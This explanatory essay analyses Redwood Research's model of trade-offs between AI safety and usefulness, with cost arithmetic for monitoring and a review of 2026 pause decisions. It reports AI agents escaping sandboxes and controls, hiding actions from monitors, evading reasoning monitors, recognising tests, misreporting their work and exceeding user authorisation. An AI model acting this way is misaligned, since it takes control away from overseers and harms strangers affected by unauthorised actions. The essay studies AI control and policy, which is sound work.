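Redwood assumes in its model that developers adopt the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Suppose better monitoring makes an AI 1 percent less useful and reduces the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. Limits on internet access make it 2 percent less useful and reduce the risk by 4 points, and refusing every question about biology makes it 6 percent less useful and reduces the risk by 5 points. A developer willing to give up 3 percent of the AI's usefulness can adopt the monitoring and the internet limits, and reduce the risk by 7 points.

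Redwood Research expects efficient choices in two situations. In one, the developer fully shares safety advocates' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks disaster would follow if a competitor one year behind caught up. In the other, the developer cares less about safety, but people who understand the risks can bargain with it. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company makes changes up to a certain total burden. If the employees choose the changes, they will ask for those that add the most safety within that limit.

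Making a hurried but careful developer more capable can make it put more resources into safety. If each extra month of lead over rivals is worth less to it than the one before, a developer with a long lead gives up less by using some of it on precautions. Redwood Research thinks this effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

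The model stops working when the pressure comes from outsiders with different beliefs or priorities, because the developer then tries to satisfy them rather than to reduce risk. If the public is worried only about biology, the developer in the example might refuse every biology question and skip the other measures. It would give up 6 percent of usefulness instead of 3, and reduce the risk by 5 points instead of 7. External assessors who concentrate on risks they can explain to their audience can cause the same problem, as can laws that require measures chosen years in advance.

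In principle, a law could avoid this by capping the yearly risk of an AI takeover and letting companies find the cheapest way to comply. Redwood Research thinks such a law is implausible. It expects companies to impose risks of perhaps 10 or 20 percent a year, and a government that believed those figures would do something much more drastic than debate the cap. If companies have to show that their risk is below a cap, Redwood Research expects inaccurate assessments to be a more common problem than a cap that is too high.

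When outsiders press a company to make its AI safer, a measure is more likely to be worth demanding if they can understand it and check that the company has carried it out. This is one reason Redwood Research favours AI control, which outsiders can evaluate more robustly than alignment. A formal proof has a similar advantage, as long as the company has proved something important.

### Concentrating the cost on dangerous actions

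An AI that costs ten times as much on every task will struggle to compete, but developers may need expensive precautions for only a few actions. If an ordinary action costs 1 and a fraction f of actions need precautions that raise the cost to 100, the average cost is

(1 − f) × 1 + f × 100 = 1 + 99f.

If 0.1 percent of actions cost a hundred times as much as the rest, the total cost rises by only about 10 percent. If 1 percent do, it nearly doubles. The extra money could pay for many more checks on each of those actions, or for a separate AI that developers have made more transparent and vetted more heavily. Actions that might warrant this include training and releasing the most advanced AI models, or moving a large company's main database.

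The calculation assumes that someone can recognise the dangerous actions before the AI takes them. Suppose 1,000 actions in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It flags 10,940 actions, of which 9,990 are false alarms. The precautions then add about 108 percent to the total cost, and 50 dangerous actions still get through. Keeping the added cost below 20 percent would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent.

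The calculation also assumes the danger lies in single actions. An AI working against its operators could spread the harm over many steps that look ordinary, or find a way around the monitor. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards with Redwood Research in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

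Developers can rely less on classifiers if they arrange the work so that dangerous actions must go through a few controlled points. Many companies give only a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account, and everyone else has to submit a request. Similarly, a developer could give only its most heavily vetted AI the credentials needed to release a new model. Nobody would then have to pick out that action from a million others. The vetted AI would still have to notice when a harmless-looking request was part of something dangerous, and the developer would have to stop other agents from getting around the restriction.

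Such restrictions can fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for about two and a half hours. That delay is acceptable when an agent is talking to a chatbot, but it would be far too long if the agent were attacking a power grid.

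Using the safe AI only for risky tasks also doesn't give anyone a reason to pay for it. If 1 percent of the firm's tasks caused all the harm in the earlier example, using the safe AI for only those tasks would add an average cost of 0.09 per task instead of 9. A firm that ignores harm to others would still rather save the 0.09, but regulators and customers would find it much easier to insist on the safe AI.

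### Whether buyers would prefer trustworthy tools

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, thinks trustworthy AI would sell better. In remarks to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, he dismisses the conflict between trustworthiness and productivity as an industry talking point. He argues that people hold back from adopting AI mainly because they feel they can't rely on it. He wants companies to stop trying to build one system that replaces people at everything, and thinks well-tested tools for particular purposes, such as mathematics, scientific research or keeping a calendar, would do more for the economy.

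This is a good argument about harm to the buyer. If the unsafe AI's mistakes cost the firm an average of 12 per task, the total cost of using that AI is 13, and the firm will choose the safe AI at 10 without any law. The argument doesn't extend to harm to strangers, because the firm can trust an AI completely to do the firm's work and still not care what the AI does to others. Buyers also need a way to recognise a reliable tool before they will pay more for it. Aguirre's other proposal, that an independent body should test AI systems before they go on sale, would help with both problems if the tests covered harm to others.

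AI companies still compete mainly with general systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI promotes for financial modelling, scientific work, slides and spreadsheets. OpenAI claims the model beats Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Buyers might prefer specialised tools if equally good ones were available, but OpenAI's emphasis on cost suggests that an expensive safety measure would be a disadvantage.

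### Decisions to pause or withhold models in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change fits Redwood Research's description of a hurried developer, which has to weigh the risk from its own AI against the risk from other people's AI.

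Suppose two developers agree that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both continue and 2 percent if both pause. If only one pauses, the less restrained rival takes the lead and the risk is 12 percent. Each should continue if it expects the other to continue, and pause if it expects the other to pause. Neither needs the threat of a fine, but each needs good evidence that the other has paused. The firm in the earlier example, however, prefers the unsafe AI whatever other firms do, so an agreement without penalties would probably do little to change its choice.

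OpenAI paused training in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after the September incident, and resumed on 1 October with the models' internet access cut off. These were real sacrifices, but the second pause ended only 11 days after the incident.

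In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less inclined than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks, but it gave misleading accounts of its actions more often in tests and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there’s a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

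The cancellation partly supports Aguirre, because customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. That makes the cancellation weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up as much to protect strangers. OpenAI's agents have affected strangers too. The Straits Times reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

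Outside pressure may also have contributed to the cancellation. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release the model, since Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day the cancellation became public. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

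On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the last released version. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first OpenAI release to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

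A more capable system with similar alignment scores is roughly what the safety-performance model predicts when developers use safety gains to increase performance. This is only weak support, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the scores would have been without the extra seven weeks of work. OpenAI also reports that it applied its strongest safeguards yet, which may reduce the risk even if the system behaves no better. But similar scores may hide an increase in risk. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi argues that developers are losing ground if scores only hold steady while the tests become more misleading and the models harder to control.
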